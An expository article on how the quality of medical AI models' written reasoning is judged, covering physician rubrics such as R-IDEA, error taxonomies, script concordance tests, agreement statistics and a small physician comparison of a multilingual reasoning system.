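# Judging the quality of a medical AI model's reasoning: physician review, automatic scoring, distillation checks and tests of faithfulness

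## Why a correct answer does not show sound reasoning

A large language model is a program that generates text one fragment at a time, having learned from a very large body of writing which fragments tend to follow which. When doctors, medical students and patients ask such models medical questions, the reply usually includes steps or reasons as well as an answer. These steps or reasons are the model's written reasoning, which research papers also call a chain of thought, a trace or a rationale. Some models write it only when the user asks for intermediate steps before the answer. Developers have trained others, called reasoning models, to write long stretches of it on hard problems.

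Sim and Chen (2025), in their review *Critique of impure reason*, distinguish the outcome of reasoning, which is the conclusion, from reasoning behaviour, which is the flow of logic leading to it. They say the vast majority of work on medical models considers only the outcome. But a model can reach the right conclusion for a bad reason and then fail on the next patient. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, imagine a medical student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student may do well in exams but will give the wrong diagnosis when a case depends on a subtle finding in the heart tracing.

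### What a multiple-choice score measures

The standard test of a medical AI model is a multiple-choice exam. MedQA, the question set that Bolla and colleagues used, follows the style of the United States medical licensing exam: a short description of a patient, a question and several options. One item describes a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single great vessel leaving the heart, and the candidate must choose which further finding to expect. This requires recognising DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and recalling that it lowers parathyroid hormone. Because the mother took lithium during the pregnancy, a candidate might wrongly choose a malformed heart valve, the kind of option that exam writers call a distractor.

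Multiple-choice tests are marked by comparing one letter with the answer key. This makes large tests easy to run, but it also means the written reasoning does not affect the score. With four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, and crude rules can do better. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) examined 839 questions from Spain's entrance exams for specialty training in four health professions and found that always choosing the longest option gets 34.6% right. The study could not establish whether the models it tested benefited from such cues.

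A model is more likely to earn an undeserved mark by making an error in its reasoning and still choosing the right option. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), a study of reasoning traces in science and mathematics, found that erroneous steps rarely affected the final answer, and attributed this to the question format. A model that writes down the wrong structure for a molecule can still choose correctly from a short list of options, whereas an error in a competition mathematics problem with an open numerical answer is much more likely to make the final answer wrong.

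Scores on these exams have also come close to the maximum. In the Spanish study, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, since superseded, answered 202 of the 203 questions for physicians correctly. García-Hidalgo and colleagues write that "a high score and a valid interpretation of that score are separate claims." When scores are this high, accuracy barely distinguishes strong models, and any differences in the quality of their reasoning have to be measured another way.

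### The reasoning text that users see

People use "the model's reasoning" to mean several different texts. Raw reasoning is the exact text the model generates before its answer. A provider's summary is a shorter version that another program writes. An explanation is part of the reply, and the model often writes it after stating the answer. A language model generates text from beginning to end, so an explanation that follows the answer cannot have helped produce it. The explanation may still correctly describe how the model reached the answer, but this is not guaranteed.

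Users of the leading commercial models do not see the raw reasoning. Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, states that no setting returns it. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but on recent Claude models they have to request it. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and provides a summary only on request. Google's *Gemini thinking* says that the default is the final output alone, that summaries are optional, and that the internal reasoning is returned only in encrypted form. What a doctor or patient sees depends on the application, but an outside application cannot display raw reasoning that it never receives.

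The exception is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return the raw chain of thought from the company's own open-weight model, and notes that its hosted models do not offer this. A researcher who grades the reasoning of a commercial model is therefore usually grading a summary or an explanation. A summary may omit a false step from the original reasoning or introduce a new one.

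Asking for an explanation can change the answer. In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) tested four open-weight models on the same 108 questions from the Spanish physicians' exam in two ways. In one run the model gave only an option number; in the other it wrote a one-sentence reason for or against every option before choosing. Three models lost 4 to 5 percentage points of accuracy when they had to give reasons, and the fourth, Google's Gemma-3-27B, fell from 77% to 62%.

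### An illustrative case

The following case is invented, as an illustration. A 61-year-old woman becomes suddenly breathless four days after a knee replacement. It hurts her to breathe in. Her heart rate is 115 and her blood oxygen is low. Her chest X-ray is clear, and her electrocardiogram (ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) shows a fast rhythm and nothing else. The options are pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), pneumonia, pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and myocardial infarction (a heart attack). A model picks pulmonary embolism, which is the correct answer, and writes:

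> Recent surgery, sudden breathlessness and low oxygen point to pulmonary embolism. The clear X-ray makes pneumonia and pneumothorax less likely. The ECG shows no ST elevation, which rules out myocardial infarction.

The last sentence is false because many heart attacks occur without ST elevation, a particular shift in the ECG tracing. Doctors look for these heart attacks with repeated ECGs and a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Embolism is still the best answer to the exam question, but a reader who applied the stated rule to the next patient with chest pain could send home someone having a heart attack.

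**Soundness** means that the written reasoning is medically correct, supported by the case and free of dangerous omissions. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) defines labels that clinicians can apply to each segment of a text. A correct segment is clinically appropriate, is supported by the case and leaves out no qualification that would change the interpretation. An incorrect segment contains a wrong statement, contradicts the case or could mislead a clinical decision. An uncertain segment is vague, overconfident or only partly true. Under these definitions, one of the model's three sentences, the one about the ECG, is incorrect. If the model had written that the ECG makes a heart attack less likely, without mentioning troponin, "uncertain" would have been the better label.

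**Faithfulness** is whether the written reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer. The text alone cannot show that here. The model may have chosen its answer based on the combination of surgery and breathlessness, with the sentence about the ECG playing no part. Or it may have used the false rule to exclude a competing answer, in which case the sentence is medically wrong but accurately describes the model's reasoning. Distinguishing these possibilities requires an experiment, such as deleting a finding from the question to see whether the answer changes. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, separate soundness from faithfulness for this reason. Their rubric gives a poor mark to a correct answer with materially invalid reasoning, and they add that no mark on it is evidence about the model's internal process.

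**Plausibility** is whether the text convinces a reader. The invented answer would convince many readers because it is short, uses the right vocabulary, deals with every option and reaches the right diagnosis. Plausibility also depends on the reader, since a cardiologist would question the last sentence and a first-year student might not. The contrast between plausible and faithful explanations comes from Jacovi and Goldberg, and Bolla and colleagues apply it to clinical models.

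**Usefulness for training** is how well a model's reasoning texts work as training material for other models. Distillation means training one model, the student, on text produced by another, the teacher. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, one of the models in the study by Bolla and colleagues, was made this way. In a distillation check, researchers train a student on a set of reasoning texts and judge the texts by how well the student then performs. Providers also have a commercial interest in this usefulness. OpenAI deletes stored reasoning when a customer switches to a less capable model or another model family, and lists this among its safeguards against distillation.

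Small changes to the case show that each of these properties can hold while the other three fail. Suppose the model writes only "Embolism fits best. Infarction needs a troponin test to exclude." This reasoning is sound, but the model may have produced the answer because the question and its key were in its training data. A reader who was taught the ECG rule may see the second sentence as an evasion, and the text may be too brief for a student model to learn anything from it. Now suppose the model writes that it chooses the first option because the first option is usually correct. If position did determine the choice, the explanation is faithful, but the method is worthless. No clinician would accept it, and a student model trained on such texts would learn to pick the first option.

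The original answer, with its false rule about the ECG, could be plausible without being faithful or useful, if the model chose it by recalling the question and students trained on similar texts did not improve. The least intuitive combination is reasoning that is useful but neither plausible nor faithful. A teacher model could write thousands of rambling transcripts, full of errors and contradictions, that had no influence on its answers. A student trained on them might still score higher, because each transcript links the features of a case to the right diagnosis, or merely because the student learns to end with a clear choice. Researchers have begun to investigate whether something like this happens in practice by auditing the individual steps that distilled models write.

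### How often correct answers rest on flawed reasons

*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is an early and much-cited study of GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images. Its results are out of date as a measure of what models can do, but its method is still instructive. The researchers gave the model 207 questions from the image quiz of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and asked it to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge, and then reason step by step to an answer, under separate headings. Nine physicians, each working within one specialty, compared every part of the responses with the journal's official explanation and rated it correct, partially correct or incorrect.

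GPT-4V chose the right option 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the physicians working without reference materials, but the difference was not statistically significant. The physicians found a flaw in at least one part of the model's response in 35.5% of its correct answers (about 60 of 169). Most of these flaws were in the description of the image (27.2% of correct answers), while errors in step-by-step reasoning (12.4%) and recalled knowledge (8.9%) were less common. In one example that closely resembles the invented case, the model correctly answered a question about abnormal pupils but gave no sound reason for excluding the Argyll Robertson pupil, which looks similar and has a very different cause.

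The newer count, by Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues, measures this kind of error specifically. Spanish physicians publish commentaries on past exam questions, and some of them explain why each wrong option is wrong. The researchers compared the models' one-sentence reasons with those commentaries. They used a model judge (a language model that grades another model's text), Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, to label each reason as the same as the physician's, different but valid, or wrong. The table gives the share of correct answers in which the model rejected at least one wrong option for a wrong reason.

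| Model | Correct answers examined | With a wrong reason | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60 | 38% | 27–51% |
| Qwen3-14B | 79 | 19% | 12–29% |
| MedGemma-27B | 72 | 15% | 9–25% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 67 | 13% | 7–24% |

In one example, an ex-smoker with chronic lung disease has newly clubbed fingers. MedGemma-27B, a version of Gemma with extra medical training, correctly named lung cancer. But it dismissed pulmonary fibrosis, a classic cause of clubbing, by claiming that it does not usually cause clubbing. The models' confidence did not predict such errors, and medical training made no detectable difference to how often they occurred.

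These percentages are probably somewhat too high, because the judge sometimes misread a reason that denied a negatively worded option and marked good reasoning as wrong. No physician has checked its grades. The models are also small by current standards, and none wrote out extended reasoning before answering.

Studies of models that write out their reasoning report fewer errors. *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, an analysis of the open-weight reasoning model DeepSeek R1, found few mistakes overall, though longer outputs were more likely to be wrong. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) reports errors in 89 of 1,008 evaluations of reasoning traces, or 8.8%. The rate ranged from 1.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 and two other models to 26.7% for Qwen3 Next 80B. The 8.8% figure covers all traces, including those that led to wrong answers, so it is not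 directly comparable with the counts above. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 returns a summary of its reasoning, so the graders presumably never saw the original text.

### Agreement beyond chance

All of these counts depend on someone's judgement that a step is wrong, so it matters whether a second judge would agree. Raw agreement, the share of steps that two raters label the same way, is a poor guide to this when most steps are correct, because the raters will often agree by chance. If two raters assign labels at random, each calling 90% of steps correct, both will say "correct" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of steps and "incorrect" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, for a total agreement of 82%.

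Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most that agreement could exceed chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two raters agree on 90% of steps and chance agreement is 82%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The figure is low here because each rater confirms only half of the steps the other marks as wrong. Out of 100 steps, both raters accept 85, both reject 5, and each rejects another 5 that the other accepts. If each rater had instead accepted half of the steps, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.8.

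Jin and colleagues had additional physicians grade the 34 questions in general internal medicine a second time. Agreement between graders (kappa) was 0.70 for the step-by-step reasoning, 0.56 for recalled knowledge and 0.47 for the image descriptions. Physicians therefore agreed least on the image descriptions, which contained most of the flaws. Across the specialties, physicians who answered more of the questions correctly also reported more flaws, which suggests that weaker graders missed some errors.

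Model judges can reach higher kappa values. In an exploratory audit by García-Hidalgo and colleagues, three judges from the same model family labelled 59 answers with a kappa of 0.76, calculated using a version of the statistic for more than two raters. The researchers still treat the labels as unvalidated and want clinicians to review them before anyone draws conclusions about safety. Related models may well make the same mistakes, which kappa counts as agreement.

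## What physicians are asked to score

Researchers may ask physicians to score a model's reasoning on a points scale, label its errors, or judge how far a new finding should shift a diagnosis. The same text can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Medical educators designed several of them for students and junior doctors, and researchers have since applied them to models.

### Scoring a written note: IDEA and R-IDEA

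When junior doctors admit a patient to hospital, they write a note that includes what is probably wrong and why. Baker and colleagues published the IDEA tool in 2015 to score this reasoning. The rater sees only the note and scores four parts, whose initials give the tool its name. The interpretive summary briefly restates the case and picks out the features that matter. The differential diagnosis lists the conditions that could explain those features. The explanation gives the reasons for the leading diagnosis, and the alternatives part covers the competing ones.

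The usual measure of reliability for a points scale like this is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). Kappa, in its basic form, treats any two different labels as a plain disagreement, but on a points scale a 7 and an 8 are closer than a 2 and an 8. The ICC takes this into account by splitting the variation in scores into the part that comes from real differences between the notes and the part that comes from the raters and from chance:

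ICC = variation between notes / (variation between notes + variation from raters and chance)

If differences between notes contribute a variance of 3 and everything else contributes 1, the ICC is 3 / (3 + 1), or 0.75. The ICC depends on the notes as well as the raters. When the notes are nearly identical, the variance between them is small, so the ICC can be low even if raters never differ by more than a point.

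Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) proposed a rubric of their own and also wrote a separate review, *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The review gives ICCs for the original IDEA tool of 0.53 for reporting, 0.64 for diagnostic reasoning and 0.63 for decision-making. At 0.53, nearly half of the variation in scores does not come from differences between the notes. The review concludes that these ICCs support using the tool to give learners feedback but not to make high-stakes decisions about them.

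Schaye and colleagues revised the tool in 2022. Their version, R-IDEA, keeps the four parts and has a maximum of 10 points, with 4 for the interpretive summary and 2 for each of the others. A common threshold for high-quality reasoning is 6 points. The ICC rose to 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.90).

R-IDEA measures how well someone has written down their reasoning. According to the review, it does not cover reasoning across a series of records, the handling of uncertainty, or whether the answer depended on the explanation. None of its four headings is a separate check on medical accuracy either. The invented answer about pulmonary embolism in the previous section explains its leading diagnosis and deals with every alternative. A grader looking for those things could give it most of the available points, even though it contains the false claim that a normal ST segment rules out a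 heart attack. A more careful grader might withhold a point, but the scale has no place to record that the claim is dangerous.

### R-IDEA scores for models

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) describes the best-known use of R-IDEA on a model. The researchers tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model that newer ones have long since replaced, on 20 virtual patient cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* teaching programme. The model wrote an assessment at each of the four stages of a case, from the first presentation in triage to the test results, giving 80 responses in total. Two senior physicians scored the responses and gave the same score to 79 of them (kappa = 0.89).

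| Who wrote the responses | Responses | Perfect R-IDEA score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 80 | 78 | 98% |
| GPT-4 | 80 | 47 | 59% |
| Attending (senior) physicians | 80 | 28 | 35% |
| Resident physicians (in specialty training) | 72 | 16 | 22% |

The gap is very large, but it may not reflect a difference in reasoning ability. In the 2024 preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, the model was prompted to give a summary of the problem, a ranked differential and a justification, which are close to what earns points on R-IDEA. A doctor who leaves an obvious alternative unexplained loses points without necessarily having reasoned any worse. The scores for GPT-4 and the physicians also came from an earlier study of the same cases, so the two graders did not compare the model's notes with the doctors' notes side by side. And when 78 of 80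 responses get full marks, the scale cannot separate a good response from a better one. The high agreement between the graders may not carry over to weaker notes, where there is more to disagree about.

On the same cases, o1-preview's large lead in documentation did not come with a detectable lead in identifying "cannot-miss" diagnoses, which a doctor must consider even if they are unlikely, because overlooking them could be disastrous. Physicians had previously listed these diagnoses for 18 of the cases. At the triage stage, o1-preview included a median of 92% of them, which was not significantly higher than the figure for GPT-4, the attending physicians or the residents. With only 18 cases, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

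Brodeur and colleagues also used a rubric that assesses the content of the reasoning more directly. On six older diagnostic cases, graders awarded points for the findings for and against each diagnosis, the diagnosis itself, and the next steps. The model's median score was 97%, compared with 74% for physicians using conventional resources, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Agreement between graders was much lower than for R-IDEA (kappa = 0.42).

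In the part of the study that drew the most public attention, physician reviewers hardly scored reasoning. The later o1 model and two attending physicians each listed possible diagnoses from the records of 76 real emergency patients. The reviewers graded these lists without knowing which came from the model. Each list they saw had up to five diagnoses and no reasons. At triage, the model's list contained the exact or a very close diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey praised the paper but objected to a press release's reference to emergency room decisions. He said the task was to offer a second opinion on the diagnosis, which is different from managing a patient in real time.

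*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, a later study, applied an adapted R-IDEA to models' raw reasoning. It gave the models 20 complex blood cancer cases in three rounds, and they had to request each test result or piece of history before they could use it. Seventeen of the 32 models returned full reasoning traces. Of the 1,008 traces scored, 91.1% reached the threshold of 6 points, and the mean score was 8.22. Yet the most accurate of the 32 models earned only 68.1% of the marks for diagnosis and treatment. The researchers say that a model judge, which they had checked against one experienced haematologist, allowed them to evaluate at this scale, so physicians probably did not assign the R-IDEA scores themselves.

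In the results section, higher R-IDEA scores went with higher accuracy across the 17 models (a correlation of 0.56), although the abstract describes the reasoning scores as "decorrelated" from accuracy. More tellingly, models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, which left many of the genetic results that determine treatment unread. Over the same period, most models wrote longer traces and their R-IDEA scores rose slightly. A model can therefore score well on R-IDEA by writing an orderly assessment of the evidence it has, even if it stopped looking too early. The rubric did capture some of the problem, since models scored lowest on the interpretive summary, with 77% of the available points, compared with 91% for the explanation.

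### Marking and classifying errors

In error marking, a physician labels the passages in the text that are wrong. This is the most direct way to judge soundness, and versions of it produced the counts of flawed reasons in the previous section. The rater needs the case as well as the model's text, because a passage can attribute something to the patient that is not in the record. Under the rubric by Jiang and colleagues, an invented finding is an unsupported claim however plausible it is, but a reasonable inference that goes beyond the record is acceptable if the model presents it as an inference.

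Error marking began with simpler texts than clinical reasoning. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) developed an error taxonomy for medical summaries in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. A rater can check a summary line by line against its source. With reasoning, the rater must also decide whether each conclusion follows from the evidence, and it might fail to in many ways.

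Researchers have drawn up taxonomies of reasoning error but have not settled on one. *A Survey on LLM-Assisted Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2025) found that the categories in use overlap. For instance, one scheme separates reading comprehension from reasoning, but when a model relies on general knowledge instead of a fact in the record, the error belongs to both. This overlap makes it hard to compare error rates from studies with different taxonomies.

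The most detailed taxonomy for clinical notes comes from Kenaston, Ayub and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive bias in LLM reasoning compromises interpretation of clinical oncology notes*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026. The team defined the categories using 600 step-by-step GPT-4 responses about the notes of 40 patients with breast or pancreatic cancer, then tested the categories on 822 responses about 24 patients with prostate cancer. In the second set, they hid the treating doctor's assessment and plan so that GPT-4 could not copy them. The tasks were to extract facts from the notes, analyse them and recommend what to do next.

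Reviewers looked for the earliest error in a response's reasoning and gave it one or more labels from a three-tier taxonomy. The first tier covers failures to understand the question or the notes. The second includes false associations and missing steps. The third contains patterns named after human cognitive biases, such as anchoring and confirmation bias. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* defines anchoring as relying too heavily on early information despite later evidence against it. In its example, a patient with known epilepsy collapses, and an ECG shows complete heart block, a failure of the heart's electrical conduction that can cause collapse. A model that answers "seizure" has anchored on the epilepsy. Confirmation bias means favouring information that supports an existing diagnosis and ignoring what contradicts it.

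The abstract reports reasoning errors in 23% of responses, but the discussion reports 19.7%. The 23% figure probably includes errors of every kind, because the discussion attributes 85.4% of mistakes to reasoning failures, and 85.4% of 23% is close to 19.7%. Confirmation bias was the most common label in extraction and analysis, at 31.6% of errors, and anchoring was the most common in recommendations.

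Unlike most error-marking studies, Kenaston and colleagues checked whether the errors had consequences. Blinded reviewers rated the likely clinical impact of 487 recommendations about prostate cancer from 1 (potentially harmful) to 5 (optimal) and judged whether each followed the American NCCN cancer guidelines. Kappa was above 0.8 for both ratings. Recommendations that contained a reasoning error had clearly lower impact scores and departed from the guidelines more often. Confirmation bias, anchoring and "stark omission" were associated with the lowest scores, while comprehension errors were rare and did little damage. This is good evidence that the labelled errors matter clinically. The study can't show how models compare with doctors, because no clinicians answered the same questions. It also tested only GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

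It is less clear what a bias label means when applied to a model. A psychologist who says that a doctor anchored is making a claim about how the doctor's mind handled information, but reviewers of a model have only its text. *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, the analysis of DeepSeek R1, explicitly warns that attributing human error mechanisms to a language model is speculative and that its own labels depend on reading the reasoning text. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) likewise says that model errors resemble human biases in outcome but have different causes. "Anchoring" is best taken as a description of text that gives a lot of weight to an early detail and little to later evidence.

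The finer labels are hard to apply automatically, even as descriptions. Kenaston and colleagues tested three models as graders and found them reasonably good at detecting when a response contained an error. But in the 120 responses where reviewers had marked an error, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assigned the matching label only 26% of the time, or 44% when the prompts went through the error types one by one.

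Error marking also works best on what the model wrote. In the blood cancer study, few traces contained a marked error, although the models did not request most of the available information in the last round. The taxonomy included a label for ending a search too early, and this was among the most common errors. But when a model never thinks of a test, the trace contains no false sentence to mark, and a rater will notice the omission only by knowing what a good doctor would have requested.

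### Script concordance: how far should a finding shift the diagnosis?

Script concordance testing does not require anyone to grade prose. The candidate reads a short scenario, a possible diagnosis and a new piece of evidence, then rates how the evidence changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). A panel of experienced clinicians answers the same item, and no single answer is treated as correct. In the traditional scoring method, the candidate gets credit in proportion to how many panelists gave the same response.

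In an item based on the invented case, the scenario is the woman's sudden breathlessness after her knee replacement, the diagnosis under consideration is a heart attack, and the new evidence is an ECG without ST elevation. Each response earns credit equal to the number of clinicians who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular response. Suppose ten clinicians answer as follows.

| Response | Clinicians | Credit |
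|---|---|---|
| −2 (much less likely) | 2 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| −1 (somewhat less likely) | 6 | 6/6 = 1 |
| 0 (no real change) | 2 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| +1 (somewhat more likely) | 0 | 0 |
| +2 (much more likely) | 0 | 0 |

A model that relied on the invented answer's false rule that such an ECG rules out a heart attack would presumably choose −2 and lose two thirds of the credit. The same error lost it no credit on the original multiple-choice question.

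McCoy and colleagues (2025) applied the method to language models in *NEJM AI*. According to the review by Jiang and colleagues, McCoy's team assembled 750 items from ten international datasets and compared ten models with medical students, residents and attending physicians. Even the reasoning models did substantially worse on these items than on conventional multiple-choice exams. The models chose −2 and +2 too often and 0 too rarely, which suggested overconfidence. Jiang and colleagues suggest that training models to write out their reasoning may encourage them to commit too early.

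*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) bases a version of the test on real emergency patients. Emergency physicians wrote 194 cases from hospital notes, each with three to five competing diagnoses. The model receives evidence one piece at a time, such as a laboratory result or a scan. After each piece, it scores the effect on a diagnosis from −2 to +2, gives a one-sentence reason and re-ranks the whole list. The cases contain 787 such items. Two physicians scored each item independently, and a third settled their disagreements. Together with the physicians' judgements on the final lists, this produced 2,555 annotations.

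The main measure is a weighted kappa, which penalises a response according to its distance from the physicians' score:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed penalty / penalty expected by chance)

The penalty is the distance between the two ratings divided by 4. If the physicians chose +2 and the model chose +1, the penalty is 0.25, and if the model chose −2, it is 1. This suits the task better than plain kappa, which would treat both responses as equally wrong. Of the eight models, Microsoft's small Phi-4 scored 0.54 and the others scored between 0.65 and 0.69. When the researchers gave the models a physician's reason for the current step, such as the observation that a fast heart rate can also come from fever or dehydration, every model improved, to between 0.72 and 0.81. Mehandru and colleagues think this suggests that the models lacked skill in weighing evidence more than they lacked medical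 knowledge, though they acknowledge that the added reasons may have just directed the models to the most relevant diagnosis.

The physicians also found the items difficult, and the two annotators chose exactly the same score only 52.6% of the time. This figure is not comparable with the models' weighted kappa, so we can't use it to tell whether the models agreed with the physicians as well as the physicians agreed with each other. But because the physicians often differed, a one-point difference between a model and the reference is weak evidence of bad reasoning. Reversals of direction are more serious. In one published example, GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning moved in the wrong direction before reaching the correct final diagnosis, an error that a test of the final answer would have missed.

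*ER-Reason* gives mixed support to the idea that written reasoning encourages early commitment. It tested two models with and without extended reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 737 non-zero updates with extended reasoning and 418 without, and its rankings of the diagnoses became significantly less like the physicians' when it used extended reasoning. GPT-5.2 made slightly fewer non-zero updates with extended reasoning (323 against 354), and its agreement with physicians did not change significantly. Both models are now out of date, and two comparisons are too few to establish a general effect.

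Script concordance tests whether a model gives evidence the right weight, which the other instruments mostly do not measure, but it does not score the written reasoning. *ER-Reason* collects a one-sentence reason for every update, but its measures use only the numbers and the rankings, so a model could score well while giving poor reasons. The method also has no way to convert phrases like "less likely" in an ordinary answer into points on the scale. Jiang and colleagues regard it as a separate task that can support a judgement about a model's reasoning, not as a way to grade free text.

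### A seven-domain rubric and its safety flag

After reviewing these and other instruments, Jiang and colleagues concluded that no single one covers clinical reasoning over a patient's full record. Theirs was a narrative review in which one person screened the sources, so they may have missed some. The rubric they then proposed is an attempt to put the pieces together. The rater sees a model's free-text response and a set of criteria that clinicians have prepared for that case, and gives a grade from 1 (absent or harmful) to 5 (exemplary) in seven domains:

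1. factual accuracy and support from the record
2. the reasoning process, which has separate grades for validity, coherence, efficiency and completeness
3. diagnostic reasoning
4. reasoning about the order and timing of events
5. the handling of uncertainty
6. clinical safety
7. communication with the intended reader

Each grade has a behavioural anchor, a short description of what a response at that level looks like. Anchors should make grading depend less on a rater's general impression, but raters can still disagree. For example, two careful physicians could give the response with the false sentence about the ECG validity grades that are two apart. One could give it a 3, which describes reasoning with one or two questionable inferences that do not materially change the main conclusion, because pulmonary embolism is still the best answer. The other could give it a 1, which describes a fundamental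 error that invalidates the conclusion or could lead to harmful management, because the rule in that sentence could endanger the next patient.

The rubric also has a separate flag for safety-critical errors, because a total or average can hide such an error behind good marks for clarity and efficiency. The review recommends a limit that good marks elsewhere cannot offset, and it cites a study by Ismail and colleagues that shows why this might be needed. Clinicians wrote 184 weighted criteria for five difficult scenarios. Models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of those the clinicians considered essential for safety. An unweighted count would have made the models look much safer than they were.

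What counts as safety-critical depends on the patient, and Jiang and colleagues say that the rubric does not specify it. Clinicians must decide which findings, actions and omissions matter in each case, which makes the rubric expensive to use on many cases. The domains also overlap. A single false statement can lower the grades for accuracy, validity and safety, so raters should record the error once and note every grade it affected. Adding up the seven grades would count such an error several times.

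The rubric is so far only a proposal. Jiang and colleagues say they have not tested whether raters agree when they use it, whether it measures what it should, or whether it is useful in practice. They call the anchors provisional and want a separate study of agreement, using a fixed version of the rubric on responses that nobody has scored before. Such a study could also examine the choice of a five-point scale, since they recommend in their own review that rubric items be broken into yes-or-no questions.

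A second anchored scale, REACT-AI, is further along in its planning. Agha, Jalil and colleagues (2026) published its protocol in *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The scale has 13 parts, including one domain for reflection on one's own reasoning, and adapts an instrument for human clinicians that reached a weighted kappa of 0.56 in 41 simulated scenarios. Physicians and model judges will both score 180 responses from six models to five urgent-care cases. The model judges will score another 3,600 responses on their own only if their weighted kappa is at least 0.60 and their ICC is above 0.75. The team expects results in winter 2027.

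### Why the rubrics cover only "expressed" reasoning

Jiang and colleagues' rubric scores "expressed clinical reasoning", meaning the quality of the information use, justification and decisions that a rater can observe in one response to one case. Agha and colleagues limit their instrument in the same way, but use the term "externalized reasoning". In the previous section's terms, both instruments measure soundness and do not measure faithfulness.

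This restriction departs from the tradition the instruments come from. Scoring with IDEA or R-IDEA assumes that a trainee's note is a meaningful account of how the trainee thought. Another teaching instrument, the Assessment of Reasoning Tool, is also used to score how learners monitor their own thinking, which according to the review makes sense only if learners are sincerely describing their doubts. The assumption is imperfect for people, who can tidy up their reasoning when they write a note, but a supervisor can at least question the trainee about it.

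Questioning a model is less informative, because its reply is also generated text. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Zeng and colleagues in which models often failed to predict how a change to a prompt would affect their own output. Further training improved the predictions, but the improvement was not consistent evidence that the models had special access to the processes behind their answers. Under the rubric, a model's statements about its own reasoning therefore count as supplementary evidence at most.

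Testing faithfulness takes an experiment. Jiang and colleagues found only one clinical study that had tested it by causal ablation, which means removing a reasoning step to see whether the answer changes. That study used multiple-choice questions.

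## How much a physician panel can establish

Physicians can judge whether written reasoning is sound by reading it, without experimenting on the model. How much their judgements prove depends on how many physicians read each text, which texts they read and what question they answered. Developers often publish a small physician review with a new medical model, and one such review gives enough detail to work out what a few dozen judgements can show.

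### Forty pairs of answers

*MED-COREASONER* (Gao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers medical questions in languages other than English. It translates the question, has a language model reason separately in English and in the local language, and reduces each line of reasoning to a list of medical concepts. It then merges the two lists, looks up relevant passages in a medical reference work and writes an answer in the local language. The idea is that models reason more consistently in English, while the local language preserves regional terms and guidelines.

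Besides running a distillation check, the Med-CoReasoner team recruited four physicians to compare the system's reasoning with that of OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In the published examples Med-CoReasoner runs on GPT-5.1, so the comparison was probably between the same model with and without the extra steps. Each physician worked in a different language (Spanish, Chinese, Korean or Japanese) and read ten pairs of responses to multiple-choice questions that both systems had answered correctly. Without knowing which system had written which response, the physicians chose a winner or a tie on each of four dimensions.

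Gao and colleagues reported percentages but no significance test. With 40 pairs, the percentages convert exactly into counts. The p-values in the last column were calculated for this report from those counts.

| Dimension | Med-CoReasoner better | Tie | GPT-5.1 better | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 21 | 9 | 10 | 0.07 |
| Soundness | 18 | 11 | 11 | 0.27 |
| Safety | 16 | 20 | 4 | 0.01 |
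| Localization (fit with regional practice) | 21 | 13 | 6 | 0.006 |

A sign test drops the ties and treats every other judgement as a coin toss. On safety, the physicians had a preference in 20 pairs and chose Med-CoReasoner in 16 of them. The chance of 16 or more heads in 20 tosses is (4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰, or 0.0059. Doubling this, to allow for an equally uneven result in the other direction, gives 0.012.

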